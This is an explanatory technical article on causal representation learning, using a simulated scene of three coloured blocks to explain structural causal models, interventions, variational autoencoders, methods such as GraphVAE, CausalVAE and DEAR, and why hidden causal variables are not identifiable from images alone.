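# Learning hidden causal variables and their graph from images and other high-dimensional data

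## Structural causal models, hidden variables and autoencoders

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the few unmeasured variables that generated raw data, and to find out which of them influence which others. The data might be the pixels of an image or the activity of thousands of genes in a cell. Knowing these variables and their influences would help predict what happens when someone changes something, which ordinary statistical prediction does not do. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although bringing in more storks would not produce more babies.

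A hypothetical dataset contains many thousands of photographs of three coloured blocks in a row. The blocks never move, and only their brightness varies. The left block's brightness influences the middle block's, which influences the right block's. Anyone given the dataset receives only pixels, without brightness readings or a list of which block affects which.

Researchers test their methods on a simulated version of this scene. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a toy "chemistry" world, in which blocks at fixed positions change between a discrete set of colours and the user chooses which blocks influence which others. *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models* (Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) uses continuous intensities instead, so that simple equations can link the blocks.

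### Equations, arrows and the camera

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of such equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes, known as its parents, and a noise term of its own:

zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ)

The noise εᵢ stands for everything else that moves zᵢ. The usual assumption is that the noise terms are independent of one another; if they were not, some common cause would be missing from the model. Much of the work on hidden causes uses the linear special case

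zᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ zⱼ + εᵢ

where the sum runs over the parents of zᵢ, and the weight Wⱼᵢ is the strength of the influence of variable j on variable i. For the blocks, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the brightness of the left, middle and right block, counted from its average, and suppose that

z₁ = ε₁
z₂ = 2z₁ + ε₂
z₃ = 0.5z₂ + ε₃

with every noise term drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Making the left block one unit brighter then makes the middle block two units brighter and the right block one unit brighter, on average.

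The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no cycles. Here it is left → middle → right, with no arrow from left to right because the left block affects the right one only through the middle. Each equation is an assignment in which the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, so rewriting the second equation as z₁ = (z₂ − ε₂)/2 is correct algebra but a false causal claim. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per equation, p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂). Other factorizations are valid, but only this one matches the mechanisms that produced the brightness values.

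Between the blocks and the data stands the mixing function g, which turns the latent (that is, unrecorded) variables z into the observed data x:

x = g(z)

For the blocks, g is the camera and the lighting. It computes the 2,500 pixel values of a 50 by 50 greyscale image from three numbers. Theorists usually assume that g loses no information, so that different brightness values always give different images. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires g to be smooth and invertible on the images it can produce, but otherwise lets it take any form. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) also allows for noise in the pixels.

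### Interventions and environments

An intervention changes the equations of one or more variables from outside the system and leaves the other equations unchanged.

- A **soft** intervention changes how the block depends on its causes. The new equation might be z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂, so that the left block still matters but only a quarter as much.
- A **perfect** intervention removes the dependence: z₂ = ε₂. The middle block still varies from photograph to photograph, but the left block no longer has anything to do with it, and the arrow between them disappears.
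- A **do-intervention** fixes the value, say z₂ = 3 in every photograph.

In all three cases, the left block behaves as before, and the right block responds to the middle block's new behavior. Under the do-intervention, the right block's average brightness is 1.5.

Forcing a value is different from observing it. In photographs where no block's brightness was forced and the middle block has brightness 3, the left block's brightness averages 1.2, since a bright left block is a likely reason for a bright middle one. If the middle block's brightness is forced to 3, the left block's brightness averages 0.

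Terms for interventions vary across the literature. Schölkopf and colleagues use "hard" or "perfect" for fixing a variable to a constant. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets a perfect intervention keep some randomness and treats the fixed value as a special case. The distinction between perfect and soft interventions matters more in practice. Ng and colleagues point out that biologists often have to use soft interventions such as RNA interference, which changes how a gene behaves without cutting it off from everything that regulates it.

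An environment is a dataset collected under one condition. Ten thousand photographs of untouched blocks make up one environment, and ten thousand with the middle block forced to 3 make up another. The camera is the same in both, so g does not change; only the equations for the hidden variables do. Moran and Aragam describe a real example, Perturb-Seq, a laboratory technique that combines gene editing with measurements of gene activity in single cells. It yields one dataset of unedited cells and one for each targeted gene. In CRL the experimenter may know only that something differed between two batches of photographs, and not which variables the intervention acted on, because those variables are hidden.

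### Causal discovery, and why pixels break it

Suppose someone had measured the brightness of all three blocks with a light meter. Finding the arrows would then be ordinary causal discovery, which Ni (2026) reviews in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. One classic method, the PC algorithm, tests which variables are independent of each other. The tests would show that left and right are correlated, but not among photographs with the same middle brightness, so the algorithm would place no arrow between them. Another method, greedy equivalence search, scores candidate graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity.

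Neither method can determine the causal graph of these blocks. With Gaussian noise, three graphs fit the measurements equally well: left → middle → right, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which the middle block drives both of its neighbours. Ni works through this case. More photographs do not help, because all three graphs can generate exactly the same distribution. But the graphs imply different experimental results. In the first, which is the true graph, brightening the left block by one unit brightens the right block by one unit, whereas in the other two it has no effect on the right block.

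An extra assumption about the noise can determine the direction of the arrows. If the noise is not Gaussian, LiNGAM recovers every arrow, because regressing a cause on its effect leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the effect but still depend on it. The arrows can also be recovered if the noise terms all have the same variance, as they do here. The brightness of the left, middle and right blocks has variance 1, 5 and 2.25, respectively. The left block has the smallest variance, so it must be the one without parents. After subtracting its influence, the remaining variances are 1 for the middle block and 1.25 for the right, so the middle block comes next in the causal order.

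An experiment also identifies the true graph. Forcing the middle block to a new value changes the right block but not the left, and only the true graph predicts this pattern.

All of this depends on the light meter, because without it we have only pixels, which are the wrong variables for a causal graph. Moran and Aragam note that intervening on a single pixel generally has no meaning. Painting one pixel white in a photograph does not brighten the neighboring block. The pixels of one block rise and fall together because the block's brightness drives them all. That brightness is missing from the data, which violates the standard PC algorithm's assumption that every common cause is included.

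So the variables have to come first, and a bad choice of variables does damage that is hard to notice. Imagine a program that describes each photograph by z₁, z₃ and a third number u = z₂ − 2z₁. Nothing is lost, since z₂ = 2z₁ + u, and the three numbers still determine the whole image. But u is just the noise term ε₂, which is independent of z₁, and the equation for the right block becomes

z₃ = z₁ + 0.5u + ε₃

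Even if causal discovery made no errors on these variables, it would return left → right ← u, a graph in which two unrelated causes share an effect. This graph omits the real arrows and adds one between left and right that does not exist among the blocks. Someone who already knew the true chain could reject u, because the chain requires the second variable to depend on the first. Subramanian and colleagues describe this circular problem, in which finding the right variables and finding the right graph each depend on already having the other.

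The shortcuts from ordinary causal discovery also become less reliable. Ni warns that rescaling a variable can invalidate the equal-variance argument, and variables constructed from pixels have no natural unit. Whether any amount of data can resolve the circularity depends on identifiability, meaning whether all models that fit the data agree on the answer.

### Autoencoders and their training objective

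Many CRL methods get their candidate variables from some form of autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes this loss as ‖x − g(z)‖², where g is now the learned decoder. For the blocks, a code of three numbers is enough, but minimizing the loss does not determine which three, because the misleading set (z₁, u, z₃) rebuilds the photographs as well as the true brightness values do.

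*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns the autoencoder into a probabilistic model of how images are generated. The model first draws a code z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z). The decoder then defines a distribution over images given that code, p(x | z). In the standard version, the prior is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For each image, the encoder returns a distribution over codes, q(z | x), instead of a single code. This distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate.

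Ideally, training would make the real photographs as probable as possible under the model. That probability, p(x), is an average of p(x | z) over every code the prior could produce, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute it exactly. A VAE therefore maximises a stand-in, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The bound is a reconstruction score minus the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior.

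Why it is a lower bound takes one more line, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here p(z | x) is the exact distribution over codes for a given image, which is also intractable. Since the last term cannot be negative, the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x). The gap between them is the encoder's error, so raising the ELBO tends to improve both the image model and the encoder.

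If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with variance τ², the reconstruction score is again a squared error, −‖x − g(z)‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant, averaged over sampled codes. The divergence is the sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) over the coordinates, which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every coordinate. Sharp reconstructions require precise codes, and hence a small σ, but the divergence penalizes small σ. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the encoder could collapse to a deterministic map and the VAE would be a plain autoencoder.

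In one training step on the blocks, the encoder takes a photograph and returns μ and σ. The program draws standard Gaussian noise ε and forms the code z = μ + σε, coordinate by coordinate. The decoder turns z into an image, and the program computes the bound and adjusts the parameters of both networks slightly to raise it. Writing z as μ + σε is called the "reparameterisation trick". It keeps the randomness in ε, so the program can work out how a change in the encoder would affect the bound.

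The standard prior has an awkward consequence for causal work. The brightness of the left and middle blocks has a correlation of about 0.89, while the prior makes all coordinates independent. The true brightness values therefore do not fit it, but the noise terms ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ fit it exactly. A VAE could match the photographs with a code made of noise terms and a decoder that first works out the brightness values and then draws the blocks. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms: the causal graph ends up as an unspecified part of the decoder, where nobody can read it off. (GraphVAE, a 2019 variant by He and colleagues, learns links between the latent variables but gives them no causal meaning.)

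### The 2021 programme and its three targets

As a remedy, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed putting an SCM inside the network. An encoder would map the image to noise terms, structural equations would turn the noise into causal variables, and a decoder would reconstruct the image from those variables. Their paper set out the research programme for the field. They observed that most work on causality starts from given variables, and they named discovering such variables from low-level data as a central problem for AI and causality.

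They also gave a reason to hope that changing conditions would help: the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution tend to come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Forcing the middle block to a fixed brightness alters one equation out of three, yet it can alter every pixel of two blocks. A description of the photographs in which the change looks small is therefore a better candidate for the causal one. They cautioned that full recovery may often be too ambitious a goal, and that which variables a method can extract depends on which interventions and shifts the data contain.

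The problem is older than its name. Moran and Aragam trace it to work by Silva and colleagues in 2006, which treated both the hidden variables and their causal structure as unknown, though only for linear models.

A full solution recovers the variables, the graph and the parameters of the equations. For the blocks, these are the brightness values in each photograph, the arrows left → middle → right, and the weights 2 and 0.5 together with the noise variance. With the variables alone, we can read each block's brightness from a photograph. With the graph as well, we can predict that dimming the right block will leave the other two unchanged. We also need the weights to calculate how much the right block brightens when the left one does, and the decoder to draw the resulting photograph.

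## What makes a representation causal

A code can be useful without recovering the hidden variables, their graph or the weights on the arrows. The extra demands on a causal code are easiest to see in a smaller scene, with two blocks whose brightness values each have mean 0 and variance 1:

z₁ = ε₁
z₂ = 0.8z₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ has variance 1 and ε₂ has variance 0.36, so z₂ has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the two brightness values have a correlation of 0.8. Someone who trains an encoder on photographs of this scene could make four claims about the code it produces.

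### Four claims about a code

The weakest claim is that the code is useful for prediction. The pair (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) is useful in this sense because it determines both brightness values and therefore the whole photograph. Only bad predictions on new photographs of the same scene would be evidence against the claim. Li and colleagues point out that good performance on a task does not show how the code is organised, since differently organised codes can perform equally well.

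Disentanglement requires more. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, describe the informal idea as each dimension of the code measuring a distinct factor of variation. Most methods also assume that the factors are independent. To pass the first test, changing the brightness of either block alone should change only one coordinate of the code, a different one for each block. To pass the second, the coordinates should be independent across many photographs. No code for these blocks passes both tests. If each coordinate tracks one block, the coordinates are dependent because the blocks' brightnesses are. The pair (z₁, z₂ − 0.8z₁) has independent coordinates, but the second one mixes the two blocks.

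The code may also come with a dependency graph, which specifies how the joint distribution of the coordinates splits into factors. The graph constrains the distribution only through its missing arrows, each of which implies that some variables are independent, perhaps once others are known. The correlation of 0.8 between the two brightness values therefore rules out a graph with no arrow between them, but fits an arrow in either direction. A graph that connects every pair of variables is compatible with any distribution, so photographs of untouched blocks could never refute it.

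The graph and equations of a causal representation must predict what happens when someone intervenes, as well as describe the images already collected. An experiment with a different result refutes them. Subramanian and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "structure learning" for finding a graph "with or without the notion of causality", and "causal discovery" for finding the structure of a structural causal model (SCM), which also covers interventions.

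A causal representation may not be the best one for every task. If it contains the two brightness values and their true equations but nothing about the background, it would be useless for telling which room a photograph came from.

### One distribution, two experimental results

Reversing the arrow gives a second model of the blocks:

z₂ = ε₂′
z₁ = 0.8z₂ + ε₁′

Now ε₂′ has variance 1 and ε₁′ has variance 0.36. To compare the models, write out the log density of the original one:

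log p(z₁, z₂) = −z₁²/2 − (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.72 + constant
= −(z₁² − 1.6z₁z₂ + z₂²)/0.72 + constant

Reversing the arrow only swaps z₁ and z₂, which leaves the last line unchanged. The two models therefore give every pair of brightness values the same probability.

Training a VAE with each model as its prior does not break this tie. With the same encoder and decoder, the reconstruction score is the same, and so is the divergence from the prior, because the two priors are the same function. The evidence lower bound is therefore equal for every photograph, and adding more photographs does not help. Penalizing the number of arrows does not help either, since each graph has one.

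The equal-variance assumption could order the three measured blocks in the earlier chain, but it doesn't determine the direction here either. If the program stores z₂/0.6 instead of z₂, both noise terms in the original model have variance 1. If it stores z₁/0.6 instead of z₁, the same is true of the reversed model. The decoder can undo either rescaling, so the assumption fits both directions. Choosing between them requires further assumptions, such as non-Gaussian noise or a known scale, or different data.

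Suppose the experimenter fixes the left block's brightness at 2. In the original model, z₁ = 2 replaces the equation for z₁ and the equation for z₂ is unchanged, so z₂ = 1.6 + ε₂, which averages 1.6. In the reversed model, z₁ doesn't appear in the equation for z₂, so the average of z₂ stays at 0. In photographs where the left block happens to have brightness 2 without intervention, the right block averages 1.6 under both models. With 100 photographs taken after the intervention, the average of z₂ has a standard error of 0.06 under the original model and 0.1 under the reversed one, so a gap of 1.6 would be easy to detect.

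The two models also disagree about individual photographs. Komanduri and colleagues describe Pearl's causal hierarchy, which puts counterfactuals above interventions, and interventions above observations. A counterfactual concerns one case that already happened. Take a photograph with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1.1, and ask how bright the right block would have been if the left one had been at 2. The calculation has three steps:

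1. Infer the noise from the photograph: ε₂ = 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.
2. Replace the equation for z₁ with z₁ = 2.
3. Recompute the right block with the old noise: z₂ = 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9.

The reversed model gives 1.1, the value in the photograph. Claims like this about a single moment are harder to test than claims about averages, because nobody can rerun that moment with a different left block.

### A task plus a constraint

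It helps to ask where in a training objective the causal claim could enter. Li and colleagues write representation learning of every kind as one minimisation problem:

minimise E[ L(g(z), T(x)) + λΩ(z, x) ], where z = h(x̃)

The encoder h receives x̃, a version of the image x, and turns it into the code z. From z, the decoder or predictor g has to produce the target T(x), and L measures the error. This first term is the task, and it controls what information the code must keep. The second term, Ω, is the constraint, which penalises codes that lack some desired structure, and λ sets its weight. Familiar methods differ in how they fill in these slots:

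| Method | The encoder receives | The target | The constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | the whole image | the same image | none |
| Masked prediction | the visible part of an image | the hidden part | none |
| Contrastive learning | one altered copy of an image | a second altered copy, picked out from among other images | none |
| β-VAE | the whole image | the same image | divergence from a fixed prior, multiplied by β |
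| CRL | any of the above | any of the above | a structure that hidden causes should have |

The β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the divergence term by a number β. At β = 1 it is the standard VAE, and a larger β pushes the code harder towards independent coordinates. This independence constraint is not causal. Li and colleagues define CRL by its causal constraint, whatever the task, although in their experiments the same constraint worked much better with some tasks than with others.

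Causal constraints can be sorted into four families. The first penalises the total strength of the arrows in the causal graph, assuming that real mechanisms are sparse. The second replaces the fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z | u) that depends on extra information u, such as a label, the time or the environment. The third restricts the decoder's functional form, for instance by making it build the image as a weighted sum of parts, each generated from its own group of latent variables. The fourth compares environments or paired images and requires certain features of the latent code to stay the same.

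The sparsity penalty has a causal motive, but it cannot tell the two-block models apart. It is 0.8 for both, since each has a single arrow of that strength. Comparing environments does separate them. In Li and colleagues' version for interventions with a known graph, coordinates that are not downstream of the intervention should have the same statistics before and after it. If the original model is true, the right block's average goes from 0 to 1.6 when the experimenter fixes z₁ at 2. The reversed graph incurs a penalty for this change, while the original graph does not, because only the original puts the right block downstream of the left one.

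This check is too lenient on densely connected graphs, because each extra arrow can only put more variables downstream and so leave fewer to compare. Something else, such as the sparsity penalty or a test of the predicted size of the change, has to count against unnecessary arrows.

Li and colleagues use video prediction to show when a constraint is worth adding. If each hidden variable in a frame depends only on variables in earlier frames, predicting the next frame gives a direct training signal for all the variables that affect it. Dropping one of them would generally make the predictions worse, so prediction may be enough without an added constraint. But in a video of a moving person, the position of one joint can limit the position of another within the same frame. A code that blends the two joints can still predict the next frame accurately without containing either joint as a separate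 variable or the relation between them. That code would be bad at predicting what happens if someone holds one joint still.

### From independent codes to structural equations

Structure can also be built into the prior. The standard VAE's prior has no arrows between latent variables, so the noise terms fit it better than the true brightness values do. For the two blocks, the distribution of the true brightness values has a KL divergence of −½ log(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51, from this prior, while the noise terms, rescaled to variance 1, have a divergence of zero. A β above 1 gives this difference more weight in the training objective.

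Shen and colleagues prove that methods with an independent prior fail to disentangle causally related factors even when training includes labels for those factors. The prior pulls the code away from the true values that the labels supply.

Ladder-type VAEs replace independence with a chain, p(z) = p(z_N) ∏ p(z_n | z_{n+1}), in which each variable, or group of variables, depends on the one above it. This makes the prior flexible. He, Gong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Variational Autoencoders with Jointly Optimized Latent Dependency Structure* that even when each link is a simple distribution, averaging over the parent's values can produce an arbitrarily complex one. But the designer fixes the chain before training, whether or not it matches the structure of the data.

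GraphVAE learns which arrows to keep between its latent variables. It numbers the variables and allows arrows only from higher numbers to lower ones, which rules out cycles. Each allowed arrow has a gate c that is either 0 or 1. The gates are the same for all images, whereas the code z differs from image to image. To get the prior for z_n, the model multiplies the value of each higher-numbered variable by its gate and feeds the results into a small network, which returns a mean and a variance. A variable whose gate is 0 therefore has no direct influence on z_n.

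To encode an image, GraphVAE makes two estimates of each variable, one from the image using a bottom-up network and one from the variable's gated parents using a top-down network. It then averages the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the top-down estimate is 2 with variance 1, and the bottom-up estimate is 3 with variance 0.25, the weights are 1 and 4, and the combined estimate is (2 + 12)/5 = 2.8.

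During training, the method samples gate settings as well as codes, so the objective averages over possible graphs. It adjusts the networks and the gates together to raise a single evidence lower bound. In *Variational Latent Dependency Learning*, an earlier workshop paper on the method, He, Gong and colleagues argue against leaving every gate open and letting the networks learn to ignore useless parents. Their reason is that latent variable models easily get stuck in local optima. In their experiments, changing whole dependencies could improve performance.

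None of this gives the arrows a causal meaning, and He and colleagues wanted a more expressive model, not a causal one. With two latent variables, the only possible arrow in GraphVAE runs from z₂ to z₁. Training can open or close its gate, but nothing in the photographs determines which block ends up as which variable, or whether each variable corresponds to one block. Shen and colleagues note that without supervision GraphVAE's variables need not be the true factors, so its learned SCM need not reflect the true causal structure. They do describe GraphVAE as placing an SCM in the latent space, and its equations look causal, since each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise.

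*CausalVAE* (2020) introduces a model in which the latent variables do stand for particular concepts, because labels tie them to those concepts. The encoder first turns an image into independent noise terms. A causal layer then converts the noise into related variables by solving a linear SCM, z = Aᵀz + ε, which gives

z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

where A is a learned matrix of arrow strengths. For the blocks, the right A has a single non-zero entry, 0.8, and the layer returns z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.8ε₁ + ε₂. Next comes a masking layer, which *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of causal discovery, writes as

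z_j = g_j(A_j ⊙ z) + u_j

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. A zero in A_j removes the corresponding variable, so the function g_j receives only the parents of z_j. With this layer, a user can intervene inside the network by fixing z₁, letting the layer recompute z₂, and decoding both into a new image.

CausalVAE requires labelled data, because it conditions its prior on labels for the true concepts. For the blocks, someone would need light-meter readings to go with the photographs. This removes much of the original problem, since the hidden variables are no longer hidden during training. Subramanian and colleagues also object that on real datasets, the "true" graph behind such labels is an arbitrary choice.

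DEAR, the method of Shen and colleagues, needs fewer labels. Its prior is an SCM, which it trains together with an encoder and an image generator. Instead of the usual VAE bound, it uses adversarial training, in which an extra network learns to tell real images paired with their codes from generated images paired with theirs, and the rest of the system learns to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. One practical advantage is that the SCM does not need a distribution with an explicit formula. The program only has to be able to generate samples from it. The full objective is

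L = L_gen + λL_sup

where L_gen compares the two kinds of pair, and L_sup compares each coordinate of the code with the label for its factor. Shen and colleagues set λ to 5 in all their experiments. The two terms can use separate samples, so most images need no labels, and the method remained competitive with about 100 labelled ones.

DEAR also needs prior knowledge of the graph. The user supplies a "super-graph" that contains all the true arrows and may also contain false ones, and training estimates the mechanisms within it. At a minimum, the user must supply a causal ordering of the variables, which still leaves many arrows to rule out when there are many variables. In the two-block example, an ordering that puts left before right already excludes the reversed model, so only the weight of 0.8 remains to be learned. Correct images of interventions would then be evidence that DEAR learned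 the mechanisms, but not that it discovered the direction of the arrow.

### Correlation without causation, and variables tied by a law

Now suppose that neither block influences the other, and a shared dimmer switch c controls both:

z₁ = √0.8 · c + η₁
z₂ = √0.8 · c + η₂

Let c be Gaussian with variance 1, and let η₁ and η₂ be independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.2. Each brightness value again has variance 1, and their correlation is again 0.8. This makes a third model with the same joint distribution, and it takes experiments on both blocks to tell all three apart:

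| True model | Average z₂ after fixing z₁ at 2 | Average z₁ after fixing z₂ at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left → right | 1.6 | 0 |
| Right → left | 0 | 1.6 |
| Shared dimmer | 0 | 0 |

An experiment on the left block alone cannot distinguish the reversed arrow from the dimmer. A program that allows only two latent variables with independent noise cannot represent the dimmer, so it has to add an arrow that does not exist to account for the correlation. Under the causal definition, the correct representation keeps both brightness values, has no arrow between them, and adds the dimmer as a third variable (or allows the noise terms to be correlated). Shen and colleagues mention earlier work by Suter and colleagues that assumes the factors are independent once a common cause is known. That assumption covers the dimmer but not the case where one block affects the other.

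Whether two factors are causally related can depend on what counts as part of the system. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes an electrical circuit in which a thermostat makes the current correlate with the ambient temperature. If the thermostat adjusts the current in response to the temperature, warming the room changes the current, so an arrow from temperature to current is correct while the thermostat is connected but not after it is removed. With or without the thermostat, temperature and current are separate variables, because neither exactly determines the other.

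The same circuit contains a harder case. Joshi and colleagues list four quantities that instruments can measure separately: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))
V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material responds to heat. Two constraints on the four quantities leave only two free to vary. A code containing only (T, I) therefore determines all the sensor readings, as does a code containing all four quantities. Joshi and colleagues regard both as valid descriptions and conclude that the right level of detail depends on the purpose and cannot be determined from the representation.

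The interventional test works well for the first law. Warming the room raises the resistance of a metal resistor, but swapping in a different resistor does not warm the room, so the causal arrow points from temperature to resistance.

In a causal graph of Ohm's law, V = IR, the direction of the arrows depends on the power supply. Suppose a circuit has a resistance of 2 ohms, a current of 3 amperes and a voltage of 6 volts. Doubling the resistance raises the voltage to 12 volts if the power supply holds the current constant, but lowers the current to 1.5 amperes if it holds the voltage constant. Resistance affects voltage in the first case and current in the second, although the law is the same in both.

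Even with a constant-current supply, where V = IR looks like a proper structural equation for the voltage, a do-intervention on the voltage fails. Setting V to 10 volts should replace only that equation, leaving the current at 3 amperes and the resistance at 2 ohms, but an ordinary resistor with those values has a voltage of 6 volts. To force the voltage to 10, an experimenter would have to attach a different supply, which changes what determines the current. The definition of an intervention assumes that one mechanism can change without the others, and here voltage and current do not have separate mechanisms.

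The choice of variables depends partly on which changes the model has to handle. If someone can adjust only the room temperature T and the current I, the code (T, I) is enough, and adding the resistance R and the voltage V would only repeat information. If a technician may also swap the resistor, R can change while T and I stay the same, and (T, I) no longer predicts the voltage.

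## Why images alone do not determine the variables or the graph

Even if everyone agrees that the blocks' brightness values are the right variables, unlimited photographs of untouched blocks may not be enough to recover them, because other variables, linked by other graphs, can generate the same photographs.

### Identifiability

A statistical model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings never produce the same distribution of data:

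if P_θ = P_θ′, then θ = θ′

The definition of identifiability compares whole distributions, so it concerns what unlimited data could determine. Identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the method used to fit it. A simulated coin shows how it can fail. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least 0. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is 69% both with μ = 1 and σ = 2 and with μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish these two settings.

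The tosses do determine the ratio of μ to σ, so the model is identifiable up to a common rescaling of the two. In general, a model is identifiable up to a stated ambiguity if any two settings that give the same data distribution differ only by that ambiguity. Settings that give the same data distribution form an equivalence class.

In CRL, the parameters are the mixing function g and the SCM of the latent variables. Moran and Aragam describe the basic problem with one identity, which holds for any invertible function m:

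x = g(z) = g(m⁻¹(m(z)))

If we replace the code z with m(z) and use a decoder that first undoes m, we get the same images. Without further assumptions, m can be any invertible function. An assumption helps if it rules out the new decoder, or the new distribution of codes, for some choices of m.

Recovering the variables and recovering the graph are separate problems. Even when light meters measure the brightness values directly, three graphs still fit the Gaussian chain.

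### Four degrees of ambiguity

Identifiability proofs in CRL usually leave one of four ambiguities unresolved. In the table, ẑ is the learned code, π is a reordering of the variables, and G is a group of variables. The last column lists what one can still learn once an experiment or a further assumption has established the arrows in the graph.

| Learned code | Relation to the true variables | Causal questions it can still answer |
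|---|---|---|
| Reordered and rescaled | ẑᵢ = cᵢ z_π(i) | Which variable affects which, and how strongly in standard deviations |
| Reordered, with a nonlinear change of each coordinate | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) | Which variable affects which, and what image results from forcing a coordinate to a given value |
| Mixed within groups | ẑ_G = Ψ(z_π(G)) | Whether one group affects another |
| Mixed by any invertible linear map | ẑ = Mz | Whether an experiment changed anything in the scene |

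Rescaling a variable does little harm. If the code stores half the middle block's brightness, the weights in the three-block chain change from 2 and 0.5 to 1 and 1. The left block's effect on the right one is the product of the weights, which is 1 either way. With a negative scale, a higher stored value means a darker block, but the decoder reverses the sign when it generates the image.

A nonlinear change of each coordinate keeps the graph but distorts averages. In the two-block scene, fixing the left block at 2 gives the right block an average brightness of 1.6. If the code stores the cube of that brightness, its average is 5.82, which converts back to a brightness of 1.8 instead of 1.6. Medians still convert correctly, because a continuous invertible change either preserves or reverses the order of values.

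Li and colleagues call the third case block-level identifiability and consider it often more realistic than recovering each variable. Suppose the left and middle blocks form one group and the right block forms another. We can learn that the first group affects the second, but not which member of the first group is responsible. The misleading pair (z₁, u), where u = z₂ − 2z₁, is an allowed description of the first group, and it has no arrow between z₁ and u.

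A general linear map also mixes variables across groups, though it cannot distort them nonlinearly. The code alone then can't be used to answer questions about an individual block. But because the map is linear, only a few labels are needed to recover it. With three blocks, light-meter readings for three photographs are generally enough to solve for M.

### Independence does not single out the variables

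Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. Nonlinear ICA assumes that the observed data are x = f(s), where the sources s are independent and f is unknown, smooth and invertible. Finding independent variables that fit this model does not guarantee that they are the true sources or trivial variants of them.

Darmois had a counterexample in 1952, which Hyvärinen and colleagues explain for two observed variables, x₁ and x₂:

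1. Keep x₁ as the first coordinate.
2. Compute the second coordinate as the share of cases with the same x₁ that have a lower x₂.
3. This share is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so the two coordinates are independent.
4. Stretch each coordinate to give it any desired distribution, including that of a true source.

The same steps also produce two independent coordinates if we start from x₂ instead of x₁, or from almost any smooth function of both variables. For the two-block photograph with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1.1, starting from the left block gives the pair (1, 0.69), and starting from the right block gives (1.1, 0.58). Both methods produce coordinates that are independent across the whole dataset, so independence is no basis for choosing between them.

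In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed how to construct families of solutions to the nonlinear problem and proved that infinitely many exist when the mixing function is unrestricted. They published a fuller account in 1999. Their argument assumes that each observation is drawn separately from the same distribution, so it applies to unordered, unlabeled photographs but can fail when the data include time order or labels.

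Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the problem to disentanglement. Their theorem starts from any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. It constructs infinitely many invertible functions that leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Suppose two blocks have independent brightness values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and consider a photograph with values (0.9, 0.5):

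1. Replace each value by its percentile. For uniform variables nothing changes: (0.9, 0.5).
2. Convert the percentiles to values of a standard Gaussian: (1.28, 0).
3. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees: (0.91, 0.91).
4. Convert back to percentiles, and from there to the original scale: (0.82, 0.82).

Rotation preserves the distribution of independent standard Gaussians, so the new coordinates are again independent and uniform. If the first block dims to 0.5 and the second stays the same, the new code moves from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.5, 0.5), so both coordinates change although only one block did. A decoder that first reverses the four steps produces the same photographs, so no method that uses only photographs can determine which code is the original.

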